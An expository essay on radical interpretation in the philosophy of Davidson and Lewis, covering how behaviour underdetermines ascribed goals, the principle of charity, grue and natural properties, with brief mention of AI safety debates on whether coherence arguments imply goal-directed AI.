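# Radical interpretation, charity and natural properties as constraints on ascribing goals

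## Why many different goals fit the same behaviour

Radical interpretation is the problem of working out what an agent believes, what it desires and what its words mean, starting from facts that can be stated without mentioning any of these. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed the problem into its present form in the 1970s. An interpretation is an assignment of beliefs and desires to an agent. Almost any stretch of behaviour makes perfect sense under many different interpretations, some of them bizarre. Davidson and Lewis each proposed constraints to rule out the bizarre ones. Philosophers still disagree about which constraints achieve this and how many interpretations remain.

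### Any behaviour maximises something

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function U, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. An agent that always takes the option with the highest number maximises U. The claim that an agent maximises some utility function is substantial only if something limits what that function can be.

Suppose a man walking through a town can turn left or right at each of three corners, so he has eight possible walks. He turns left, then right, then left. Let U be 1 for that walk and 0 for the other seven.

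| Corner | What he does | U if the walk goes as it did | U if he turns the other way here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Turns left | 1 | 0 |
| Church | Turns right | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge | Turns left | 1 | 0 |

At every corner, the turn the man takes leads to 1 and the other turn leads to 0, so he maximises U perfectly. If he had gone right at the bakery, he would have perfectly maximised a different function, with its single 1 in another place. U is built only from the record of his turns, so it fits him equally well whether he is heading for the station, lost, or tossing a coin.

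AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the same construction in general form: for any history of behaviour, an agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a stronger version in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He starts from an agent's whole policy, meaning a complete list of what it would do after any sequence of events, and sets U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then collects 1 at every step, and no other policy does better. Finding out what the walker would have done if the road at the church had been closed therefore wouldn't settle what he was after, because the same method gives a utility function that rewards whatever he would have done.

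So in this sense, everything that does anything has a goal. Even a creature that only twitches on the ground maximises a suitable function (Grace 2021). The walker's U also doesn't help anyone predict him, because an observer can write it down only after the walk. But someone who supposes that he is heading for the station can predict his turn at a fourth corner, and can be wrong about it.

Shah was responding to an argument that advanced AI would be dangerous. According to this argument, agents with incoherent preferences can adopt strategies that are certain to leave them worse off. A very capable agent would make no such mistakes that people could notice, so people should model it as maximising expected utility, and agents that do this are dangerous. Shah accepts the model but denies that the danger follows, because an agent can fit the model without pursuing anything in the ordinary sense.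 This leaves open whether people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

A natural reply is that the trick works only because U may rank entire histories. Suppose a woman with an apple pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. If she can care only about the fruit and money she ends up with, and prefers more money to less, then no utility function can explain her trades, provided she knew where they led. But one can if she may also want to have gone round the circle. "Maximises U" therefore regains some content once we limit what U may reward. However, we cannot infer that limit from her trades, because they fit the desire to go round the circle perfectly well.

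### Beliefs make it worse

The trader knew what each swap would bring. Most agents act on beliefs that are uncertain and sometimes false. Credence is degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1, and P stands for an agent's credences as U stands for its utilities. The two combine in the expected utility of an action:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Here a is an action, w ranges over the ways things might turn out, and P(w | a) is the agent's credence in w on the supposition that it does a. An action's score is the sum, over every w, of that credence times the utility of w. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* sets out a model, drawn from Lewis's writings, in which the agent takes whichever available action scores highest. The model makes precise the familiar idea that people tend to do what would serve their desires if their beliefs were true.

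Taking beliefs into account makes it harder to infer what someone wants from what they do. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, takes an example from Lewis that shows why. Mary orders mushroom soup. The ordinary explanation is that she wants soup and thinks that ordering it will bring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soup is worth 10 to her, anything else is worth 0, and her credence that the order will bring soup is 0.95. Ordering then has an expected utility of 9.5, and sitting in silence has 0. The expected utilities are the same if she instead values a saucer of mud at 10 and anything else at 0, and has a credence of 0.95 that ordering mushroom soup will bring her mud. Her order fits both interpretations equally well, and it would fit any other goal if her beliefs were adjusted to match.

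Odd behaviour can also be explained by a sensible desire and strange beliefs. Suppose a man wants an umbrella with him when it rains and not when it is dry, but over a month the days he carries one have no relation to the weather. If we suppose he believed it was rainy on exactly the days he carried it, every choice he made was right given his beliefs. The economist Eduardo Zambrano (2005) showed more generally that if an analyst knows nothing of an agent's payoffs or beliefs and sees only its sequence of actions, any sequence can be the choice of an agent that maximises utility. How much the analyst can predict by assuming that an agent maximises utility therefore depends on what the analyst already knows about the agent's situation.

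When the waiter brings the soup, Mary can see that it is soup, and she eats it contentedly. This largely rules out the interpretation that she wanted mud. Schwarz points out that everyday psychology connects beliefs to perception as well as to action, with people continually forming mostly true beliefs about what is in front of them. If Mary had wanted mud, she would have noticed that she hadn't got any. To maintain that she wanted mud, an interpreter would have to suppose that she looks at soup and believes she sees mud, and make similar assumptions about every meal.

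A more contrived explanation still fits after the soup arrives. Perhaps Mary wanted a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is observing it, and believes that she has got one. Nothing she sees can count against this, since she never sees unobserved soup. Asking her doesn't settle it either. She will answer that she wanted ordinary mushroom soup, but she may use "ordinary mushroom soup" to mean the kind that turns into a kangaroo. Her answer is evidence of what she wanted only if the interpreter already knows what her words mean, and that is one of the things the interpreter has to work out.

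Lewis argued that, in a simplified model, rival interpretations always fit an agent's perceptions and actions equally well. Researchers who try to infer a machine's rewards from its behaviour face a similar problem. It remains unclear how serious the problem is. Schwarz, in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, observes that the rivals in Lewis's argument differ only over somewhat remote possibilities, and doubts that many would remain in a less simplified model.

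### Grue

The soup that turns into a kangaroo matches ordinary soup except where nobody looks. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this pattern famous with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a fixed time, say noon today, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. The word groups some green things with some blue things, and none of them has to change colour at noon.

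A stone is grue if it is first examined before noon today and is green, or is not examined before noon and is blue. If every emerald examined so far is green, then this morning every one of them is also grue. But expecting an emerald first examined at one o'clock to be grue means expecting it to be blue. Goodman asked why the emeralds already examined are evidence that all emeralds are green and not, equally, that all emeralds are grue. A similar problem arises in interpreting behaviour. If a jeweller spends the morning picking green stones out of a tray, everything she does before noon fits both the goal of finding green stones and the goal of finding grue ones.

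Waiting until one o'clock would help somewhat. If she then passes over a blue stone that nobody had examined before, she was not looking for stones that are grue with a noon cut-off. But other such properties have their cut-off at midnight or next year, and others depend on a place she will never visit. Each new observation rules out some of these properties but leaves others.

Philosophers call contents of this kind gerrymandered, after electoral districts whose boundaries politicians draw to get the result they want. A property is natural, by contrast, to the extent that its instances really resemble one another. Green things resemble one another in colour, but a green stone from this morning's tray and a blue one still in the ground may share nothing in colour except being grue. Naturalness comes in degrees. In an example of Schwarz's, being a tiger is more natural than being an animal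 that looks like a tiger from a distance, which might include a carefully painted dog.

A saucer of mud is a baffling thing to want, but the desire is not gerrymandered. As Schwarz remarks, a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. So a preference for natural contents might rule out the grue and kangaroo cases and still allow us to ascribe a craving for mud to Mary. Some other constraint has to rule out that craving, which raises the question of whether it could rule out grue as well.

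### From the rabbit to Karl

W. V. O. Quine, who taught Davidson, came to the problem through language. In the scenario he called radical translation, a translator meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker assents when another rabbit appears and dissents when an owl does. After enough trials the translator is confident, but a second translator has written down "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, such as an ear, so the speaker's answers support both translations equally. They give the same support to "Lo, a rabbit time-slice", where a time-slice is the rabbit during a short stretch of its life.

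The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's scepticism as constitutive, not epistemological, because he claims there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to, so more data would not help the translator. His argument relies on his physicalism, the view that either the physical facts settle the facts about a subject or there are no such facts. For translation, he took the relevant physical facts to be how speakers are disposed to respond.

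In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) allows the interpreter much more evidence. He imagines someone who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, the light and sound that reach him, the particles that make him up, his physical history and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The interpreter must use these facts to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Since the facts include what happens inside Karl's head, any remaining indeterminacy is not due to observing him only from the outside.

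Lewis says that nobody is meant to carry out this investigation. He uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?" This question, about what makes it true that Mary wants soup rather than mud, is easily confused with the question of how anybody could find out what she wants. We can gather evidence by watching her, asking her or perhaps some day scanning her brain, though our conclusion may be mistaken. Similarly, a football supporter outside the stadium may take a whistle as evidence of a foul, but the rules determine what counts as one. Radical interpretation looks for the corresponding rules for belief and desire. More data about Mary cannot replace these rules, because they determine which data count towards her wanting one thing or another.

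"People seldom want mud" is a useful rule of thumb for guessing at Mary's desires, and a good record is enough to justify it. If a principle instead helps to constitute desire, it partly determines what she wants, so where such principles don't settle what she wants, there is no further fact for better evidence to uncover. Lewis accepts this. If all the physical facts leave two interpretations of Karl equally good, then it is indeterminate which is correct, and a second Karl, physically identical to the first, could not differ from him in what he believes or wants.

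Davidson's answer was a principle of charity. To interpret someone at all is to find their beliefs largely right and largely coherent, so an interpretation that makes Mary wrong about every dish on the menu fails. Lewis had a version of charity too, but many readers associate him with the view that when several interpretations fit an agent equally well, the one with the more natural contents is correct. Green is then preferred to grue, and soup to kangaroo soup. On the rival view, reasonableness is enough to rule out the odd interpretations without appealing to naturalness. The reason Mary does not want the kangaroo soup is much the same as the reason she does not want the mud, which is that neither is a reasonable thing to want. Schwarz argues that Lewis could have dropped naturalness from his theory without great damage.

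## Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson starts from the attitude of holding a sentence true, which an interpreter can recognise without knowing what the sentence means. Suppose a woman in Hamburg looks out of the window and says "Es regnet" with apparent sincerity. A visitor who knows no German can tell that she holds the sentence true, but not what it means or what she believes. She holds it true partly because of what the words mean in her language and partly because of what she believes is happening outside. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, calls this attitude "the vector of two forces". The visitor could work out what the sentence meant if he knew what she believed, or what she believed if he knew what the sentence meant, but he knows neither.

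People solve small versions of this problem all the time. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the smaller mast, which distinguishes the two boats. But if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, it is more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You then reinterpret his word so that you can attribute a reasonable belief to him.

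### Solving for meaning

The visitor can use the same method from scratch. He notes when the woman holds "Es regnet" true and finds that she mostly does so when it is raining near her. He assumes that she is usually right about the weather around her. From this he can infer what she believes on those occasions, so he only has to find the meaning. He hypothesizes that "Es regnet", said by her at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near her at that time. He keeps testing this hypothesis. If she also accepted the sentence whenever a neighbour hosed down the roof, he would have to ask whether it was about falling water in general or whether the hose had fooled her.

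There is no limit to the sentences a speaker can form, so nobody could interpret them all one at a time. Davidson therefore wants a finite set of rules that yields a truth condition for every sentence. He took the form of these rules from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had defined truth for formal languages. If "Schnee" refers to snow under one rule and "ist weiss" applies to white things under another, it follows that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

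A perverse theory might pair that sentence with the condition that grass is green. Taken alone, this pairing is accurate, since snow is white and grass is green. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the theory would fail because "Schnee" occurs in many other sentences, and German speakers point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee". The interpreter revises the rules, then the beliefs he has ascribed, then the rules again, until together they fit what speakers say and do.

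### Coherence and correspondence

The assumption that a speaker is mostly right has two parts. Coherence is the assumption that her beliefs are largely consistent logically. Correspondence is the assumption that, in the simplest cases, she believes what the interpreter would believe in her position, because the same surroundings affect them both.

A puzzle in *The Rationalization of Utterances* (Abreu 2017) shows how much depends on coherence. Two children come in from the garden with muddy faces, and each can see only the other's. Their mother tells them that at least one of them is muddy and asks each whether he is. The first child sees mud on the second, so he can't tell. Then he notices that the second is hesitating too. If the first child's face were clean, the second would have known at once that his own was muddy. So the first child concludes that his own face is muddy. He can infer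 this from the second child's silence only by assuming that the second child is reasoning properly and wants to answer.

Correspondence has most force for sentences about what people can openly observe. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), Davidson gives rough guidance about where an interpreter should insist on agreement. Agreement about observable things usually matters more than agreement about what is hidden or inferred, and agreement about general regularities matters more than agreement about single cases. He adds that such rules are hard to make precise.

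Davidson holds that an interpreter cannot do without charity. Until the visitor has matched some of the woman's sentences with conditions in the world, he has ascribed no beliefs to her, so he has nothing to count as a mistake. He therefore cannot check whether she is reliable before deciding how charitable to be. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, draws the same lesson from Davidson and suggests that the work of the American philosopher Stanley Cavell may explain why charity isn't optional.

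This argument shows that an interpreter has to assume agreement in order to begin, but not that the speaker really agrees with him. Davidson gets from the first claim to the second through interpretivism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. On this view, the speaker has no hidden set of beliefs that could make the best interpretation wrong. Someone who rejects interpretivism can accept charity as a method and still doubt its results.

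### From belief to desire

In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson had already suggested decision theory as a model for interpretation. Frank Ramsey had faced a similar problem in the 1920s, because people's choices result from their credences and utilities together. Suppose a woman who prefers tea to coffee can have either tea if Ann is at home and coffee if Ann is out, or the reverse. If she doesn't mind which offer she gets, and doesn't otherwise care where Ann is, she must think Ann is as likely to be at home as out. Ramsey used even chances of this kind to measure how much people value different outcomes, and then used those values to work out their other credences.

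A radical interpreter cannot offer a speaker bets, because they do not yet share a language. Davidson therefore turned to a version of decision theory by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which needs no explicit bets. Jeffrey starts from a person's preference for one proposition to be true rather than another. Davidson replaces propositions, whose content is already known, with sentences that nobody has yet interpreted, so his basic evidence is that a speaker prefers one sentence to be true rather than another.

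Give utility 0 to any sentence that is true whatever happens, such as "It will be sunny or it won't". Its utility is also the average of the utilities of the two ways it could come true, weighted by the speaker's credence in each. For any sentence s,

P(s) × U(s) + P(not-s) × U(not-s) = 0

Since the two credences add up to 1, it follows that

P(s) = −U(not-s) / (U(s) − U(not-s))

If a sunny day is worth 1 to her and any other day is worth −0.5, her credence in sun is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or one third.

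To use the formula, the interpreter must know which sentence is the negation of which. Davidson argues that the interpreter can learn this from the speaker's preferences too. He looks for an expression that joins pairs of sentences and affects her preferences in a pattern that only "not both" could produce. Once he has found it, he can identify "not", "and" and "or", because each can be defined using "not both"; for instance, "not s" is equivalent to "not both s and s".

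At this stage he could assign a credence and a utility to each of her sentences without knowing what any of them is about. He now watches what raises and lowers her credences. If her credence in "Der Kaffee ist fertig" is high when the coffee is ready and low when it isn't, he takes the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. For words further from observation, he looks at which sentences she treats as evidence for others. Davidson offers this to show that someone could in principle recover belief, desire and meaning together, and says it doesn't describe how people understand each other in daily life. He returned to the idea in *The Structure and Content of Truth* (1990).

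This bears on what Mary wanted when she ordered mushroom soup. On Davidson's view, her belief about what is in the bowl is about soup because soup causes it. That counts against interpreting her as wanting mud, so the interpreter doesn't have to judge whether mud is a reasonable thing to want. He can reject on similar grounds the interpretation that she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo, since it requires her to have a false belief that nothing in her surroundings would explain.

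But some strange goals require no strange beliefs. The man who turned left, right and left might have wanted exactly that walk for its own sake, knowing where every turn led. His preferences would be coherent and his beliefs true. As Davidson says, decision theory requires a person's values and beliefs to fit together rationally, but it does not require the ultimate values themselves to be rational. To exclude the walker's odd goal, an interpreter needs charity about desires as well. Davidson argues for this in *Expressing Evaluations* (1984), where he holds that we can understand other people's values only against a background of values we share.

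### Could most beliefs be false?

Davidson argues that people can't be wrong about nearly everything, because the content of a belief depends partly on the person's other beliefs. If they could be, charity would often mislead us. Suppose Tom says that whales are fish. We take him to have a false belief about whales. Now suppose he adds that whales have feathers, nest in chimneys and weigh less than an apple. Each addition makes it more plausible that he is talking about some bird rather than being wrong about whales. He can have a false belief about whales only if he has enough true beliefs about them for whales to be his subject.

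So far this shows only that Tom must agree with his interpreter about a good deal, and they might share their mistakes. Davidson once tried to rule this out by imagining an interpreter who knows everything. Using the ordinary method, she would find that people largely agree with her, and since all her beliefs are true, most of theirs would be true too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* reports that he came to regret this example and that it disappears from his later work. The example also gives a doubter little reason to change his mind. He doubts that her charitable method identifies people's beliefs correctly, and unless it does, the agreement she finds doesn't show that those beliefs are mostly true.

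Davidson's better argument is that the simplest beliefs are about the things that cause them. If rain generally leads the woman in Hamburg to accept "Es regnet", her belief is about rain, and it is true when rain causes it. A garden hose can fool her now and then, but if hoses had always caused her to accept the sentence, it would have been about hoses.

Davidson's causal argument makes it hard to be wrong about everything one has ever perceived, but it leaves room for large and systematic error. If someone moved a woman from Hamburg overnight into a perfect replica of her flat, where sprinklers imitate rain, her words would still mean what they meant before. In the morning she would therefore be wrong about the weather, her address and the people downstairs, though still right about what rain is and where she lived last year. The argument protects beliefs far from perception even less. A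 whole society can believe that spirits cause fevers, though no spirit has ever caused anything.

Making causes part of content also has a drawback. In Davidson's thought experiment, lightning destroys his body and turns a nearby dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica behaves just as he did, but Davidson denies that it has any thoughts, because it lacks a history of contact with the things its words seem to be about.

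### Grue and the common cause

Rain reflects light, the light reaches the woman's eyes, nerves fire, and she says "Es regnet". Every link in this chain is a cause of what she says, so Davidson has to explain why her belief is about the rain and not about her retina. He compares the problem to surveying, where a surveyor locates a distant tree by drawing a line to it from each of two known points and finding where the lines cross. Similarly, when two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, an interpreter can trace both sets of responses back to a shared cause, which is the rain, since each person has her own retinas. Davidson calls this triangulation, and he came to think that only creatures that have interacted in this way have thoughts with definite content.

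Triangulation helps to settle how far away the relevant cause is, but not which of its features matters. When the jeweller from the last section holds up an emerald before noon and says "green", the stone is both green and grue. Here Davidson relies on what people find similar. In *The Second Person* (1992) he describes a child learning the word "table". The child and the adults around her all find tables similar, and the adults find her responses to tables similar. People also find green things similar, but nobody finds grue things similar. An interpreter who hears "green" naturally looks for a feature that he and the jeweller would both notice.

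Correspondence supports the same reading. Suppose that at one o'clock someone shows her a green stone that nobody had examined before noon, and she calls it "green". She is right if the word means green and wrong if it means grue. The interpreter doesn't have to wait until one o'clock, because his theory is also meant to cover what she would say in situations that haven't arisen.

A rival interpreter can avoid this result by reinterpreting more of her words. Davidson invented suitable predicates in *Emeroses by Other Names* (1966). A thing is an emerose if it is an emerald that someone examines before a fixed time, or else a rose. It is gred if it is green and someone examines it before then, or else red. If emeralds are green and roses are red, all emeroses are gred. So an interpreter who takes the jeweller's "All emeralds are green" to mean that all emeroses are gred still finds that she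 speaks the truth. If charity meant only finding as many true beliefs as possible, it would give him no reason to prefer the ordinary reading. He has to appeal to simplicity, which *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* includes among the things an interpreter should consider, and to the fact that people do not respond to emeralds and roses as things of one kind.

A critic may object that describing the jeweller as responding to green rather than grue already sorts her behaviour by our own standards of similarity. Davidson thinks an interpreter has no other standards to use. He excludes grue because creatures like us don't classify things that way. Anyone who thinks green would be the better candidate regardless of which similarities creatures noticed will want a further reason to prefer it, and Lewis's natural properties seem to provide one.

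### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson accepts that more than one interpretation will fit all the evidence, and he compares the alternatives to scales of measurement. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both figures describe the same temperature. Unlike Quine, then, he thinks there are facts about what people mean, which different theories can describe in different ways.

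Some cases fit this comparison well. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before. If he adjusts "visit" to match, a wish to visit Rome will also come true in the same circumstances, so the difference looks like one of notation.

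Utilities are less straightforward. Davidson notes that in Jeffrey's theory an interpreter can sometimes assign a person different utilities and compensate by assigning her different credences. Suppose a woman cares whether tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. Here are two interpretations of her, with invented numbers. On one she mildly dislikes rain, and on the other she dreads it.

| Tomorrow will be | Credence (mild dislike) | Utility (mild dislike) | Credence (dread) | Utility (dread) |
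|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Cloudy | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rainy | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −6 |
| Sunny or cloudy | 2/3 | 0.5 | 5/6 | 1.2 |
| Sunny or rainy | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Cloudy or rainy | 2/3 | −0.5 | 1/2 | −2 |

Both interpretations rank the six sentences in the same order, so her preferences among them are not enough to decide between the two. But the interpretations differ in more than their units. If she mildly dislikes rain, going from cloud to rain is as big a loss to her as going from sun to cloud. If she dreads rain, the first loss is three times as big as the second. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, by contrast, never changes how two differences compare in size. Other evidence might settle the matter. If she has seen records showing that it rains on a third of days at this time of year, charity favours the interpretation that gives her a credence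 of one third.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case where the difference between two interpretations is harder to treat as a difference in notation. A woman calls emeralds "blue". Davidson allows her interpreter to decide either that she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them, as long as he keeps to his choice. If she says she wants a blue stone and someone gives her an emerald, she has what she wanted on the first interpretation but only thinks she does on the second. The interpretations therefore differ on whether her desire has been satisfied, whereas thermometer readings on different scales never differ on whether water is boiling.

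More evidence would usually help to decide between the two interpretations, such as what she calls sapphires and whether she can tell them from emeralds by sight. But if both fit all possible evidence, they would ascribe rival goals to her, and the comparison with temperature gives no reason to treat that as harmless.

### Truth or explicable error

The American philosopher Richard Grandy objected, in *Reference, Meaning and Belief* (1973), that interpreters should not simply aim to ascribe true beliefs. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher who is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who wanted Paul to be right would take him to mean the man in the garden. But Paul has no idea that this man is there,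 and anyone would have mistaken the water for a martini.

Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that are connected to each other and to the person's surroundings in ways as similar to our own as possible. If we would have made a mistake in the person's place, we should ascribe that mistake to them.

Davidson can accept most of this. In his 1974 paper, he already tells the interpreter to allow for explicable error. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's talk of maximising agreement is misleading, because his interpreter asks what she would believe in the speaker's position and considers what she knows about the speaker's history and values. On that reading, Paul is wrong about the man in front of him.

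The change weakens any general guarantee that people are mostly right. Someone who has read only censored newspapers will have many explicable false beliefs, and under the principle of humanity we should ascribe them. Only the causal argument then supports the claim that most beliefs are true, and it works best for simple perceptual beliefs. Grandy's principle also covers desires from the start, since we apply it by considering what we would want in the other person's place. This makes it similar to Lewis's version of charity, which concerns what a person ought to believe and desire.

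### Irrational people

Coherence faces a challenge from psychology. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most of their subjects thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) and earlier work, the philosopher Stephen Stich drew on such experiments to argue that people often reason badly and that we can easily ascribe beliefs to them when they do. If he is right, being rational cannot be a condition of having beliefs.

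One reply is that the experiment itself depends on an interpretation. Psychologists can count an answer as irrational only if they assume that their subjects understand the sentences the same way the psychologists do, and Davidson remarks that experimental results have repeatedly cast doubt on this assumption. Someone who reads the two options side by side might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case her answer would not be a mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the option to rule out this reading, fewer subjects made the error, but some still did.

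Davidson's further reply is that he never required perfect coherence. He says that large or obvious departures from rationality make it harder to understand what someone believes. The people judging the Linda case can read, follow instructions and give sensible reasons for their rankings, and we can identify their error only against this background. Davidson also allows that a mind may be loosely divided, so a person can hold conflicting attitudes without bringing them together.

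These replies protect Davidson's position but leave it vague. Stich's evidence counts against a principle that requires people to obey every rule of logic and probability, but Davidson's principle requires coherence only up to a point he doesn't specify. He admits that some of the norms he has stated are crude, vague or too rigid. An interpreter may have to choose between ascribing an ordinary goal with a little confusion and ascribing a bizarre goal with perfect coherence. To choose, the interpreter would need to know how much confusion is acceptable.

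Stich also questioned why the boundary should matter. He argued that even if we would refuse to call a very irrational creature's states beliefs, this might only show that our concept of belief is tied to minds like ours.

### Copies of ourselves

A similar worry is that charity leads an interpreter to ascribe her own beliefs to everyone else. Davidson replies that the method cannot eliminate disagreement and is not meant to. Two people can disagree about whether whales are fish only if they share enough beliefs for both to be talking about whales. He adds that when others seem to think differently, no general principle forces us to say that they have different beliefs rather than different concepts.

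This answers the worry about people whose lives overlap with ours, but it is less reassuring about minds that differ from ours on a large scale. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had beliefs or concepts radically unlike our own. He also holds that if we can't translate what seems to be a language, that is evidence that it isn't one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denies for related reasons that animals without language have beliefs and desires in the full sense, though we may find it useful to describe them as if they did. On his view, a dog waiting at the door at six o'clock does not, strictly speaking, believe that its owner is coming home.

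Many people will think that the dog believes this, or at least that our inability to interpret a creature could be our failing rather than a fact about the creature. Davidson needs interpretivism to move from what an interpreter could make sense of to what there is to understand. If some minds have goals that no human interpreter could recognise, an interpreter who applies charity will either ascribe more familiar goals to them or deny that they have any.

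## Lewis's theory of radical interpretation and eligible content

Lewis's 1974 paper about Karl began as a conversation with Davidson and also relies on charity. But Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, whereas Lewis prefers to start from Karl's behaviour and what has reached his senses. On this approach, Karl's speech is at first just more behaviour, so a creature could have beliefs and desires without a language.

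### Good reasons and shared values

An interpreter who knew every physical fact about Karl would still need principles to connect those facts with beliefs and desires. Lewis takes these principles from what he calls our general theory of persons, the commonplaces people use to explain one another. For example, we expect people to notice what is in front of them and to do what they think will get them what they want. Lewis holds that these commonplaces partly define belief and desire, so Karl has beliefs and desires only if something about him more or less conforms to them. The claim that nearly every human being meets this condition is therefore empirical, but so well confirmed that people take it for granted.

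Two of Lewis's principles directly limit which beliefs and desires Karl can have. One of them, Rationalisation, requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour. Lewis puts this in terms of expected utility. The way Karl behaves at a given moment should have at least as much expected utility as any alternative open to him. By behaviour Lewis means bodily movement, such as fingers moving along a certain path. The interpreter can't describe the behaviour as "signing a cheque", because whether Karl is signing a cheque depends on what he intends, which the interpreter has yet to work out.

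Rationalisation excludes very little by itself, since an interpreter could always suppose that Karl craves whatever movements he makes. Charity requires her to represent him as believing and desiring what he ought to. She has to judge what he ought to believe and desire by her own standards. Lewis accepts this, and asks whether it would be better for her to go by an opinion she doesn't hold.

Lewis prefers a version of charity that allows for the life Karl has led, rather than a crude one that would simply give him our own beliefs and desires. He suggests that a single inductive method, or way of getting from evidence to beliefs, should lead roughly to our beliefs when we apply it to our evidence, and roughly to Karl's when we apply it to his. If Karl has seen hundreds of swans, all of them black, he should believe that swans are black, as we would if we had seen only those.

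Lewis treats desires similarly, separating the things people want for their own sake from those they want because of their beliefs. Suppose Karl refuses an aspirin that we would gladly take. If he thinks it is poisoned, he may share our basic values completely, since he wants his headache to stop but wants even more to stay alive. A single set of basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. Lewis says "roughly" because upbringing also makes a difference. Karl may never have learned to be wary of hasty generalisation, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

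Shared basic values also count against ascribing the odd goal to the man who turned left, right and left, since we have no basic desire for such a walk. Lewis's interpreter would therefore look for a more familiar goal, such as reaching the station.

Lewis's other four principles concern language, and the most important is truthfulness. Suppose Karl wants to shout "Ionlay!" only if a lion is present, believes that his neighbours want the same, and, whenever he hears them shout it, comes to believe that a lion is present. If the neighbours have matching attitudes, the shout means that a lion is present. The remaining principles are that a finite set of rules should generate the meanings of Karl's sentences, that what he can be brought to say should normally express what he believes, and that his beliefs and desires should be the same whether we put them in his language or in ours.

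Lewis doubted that Davidson could work out what people believe and mean by starting with the sentences they hold true. He thought this neglected what people reveal about their beliefs through actions other than speech, such as going back for an umbrella after looking at the sky. Davidson's later use of decision theory partly answers this objection by considering preferences as well as assent, but its evidence still consists of attitudes to sentences.

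### From the person to the inner state

Lewis later called his 1974 paper "too behaviouristic", in a letter that Elliott quotes. In that paper he had ascribed beliefs and desires directly to Karl, on the basis of Karl's evidence and behaviour. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, insists that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour. He asks which beliefs and desires make best sense of the behaviour that a particular inner state typically causes, whereas a behaviourist asks which make best sense of how the person is disposed to behave.

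Lewis relies on analytic functionalism to say what kind of inner state a belief or desire is. This is his view that mental states are whatever inner states fill the causal roles described by everyday psychology. People use everyday psychology much as they use grammar, in that they can recognize a good explanation without being able to state the principles behind it.

Mental states influence one another, so a definition of one may have to mention the others. Lewis avoids this circle by defining all the states at once, a technique he credits to Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap. For example, a tiny psychology might contain only thirst, the belief that there is water nearby, and the intention to drink. We can replace these three names with variables and say that a person has inner states X, Y and Z such that lack of water causes X, light from a glass of water causes Y, and X and Y together cause Z, which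 makes the hand reach for the glass. This description uses no mental words, so we can define thirst as whatever state takes the place of X.

The description also leaves open what X is made of. Lewis expects it to be a pattern of nerve cell activity in human beings, but the definition also allows currents on a silicon chip or the jangling of a vast collection of beer cans. He mentions space aliens and artificial intelligences as possible cases where very different states fill the same roles.

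Lewis thinks that a state deserves the name if it comes close enough to filling its role, and that how close is close enough is vague. This matters for the worry about irrational people that psychologists' experiments raised for Davidson. On Lewis's view, everyday psychology includes the expectation that people will overlook things, reason badly and hold conflicting beliefs, so the rationality that helps define belief is the imperfect kind ordinary people have. Elliott therefore objects to the common description of Lewis as looking for the interpretation that makes an agent as rational as possible. That interpretation would credit people with better reasoning than everyday psychology leads us to expect.

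### Fit

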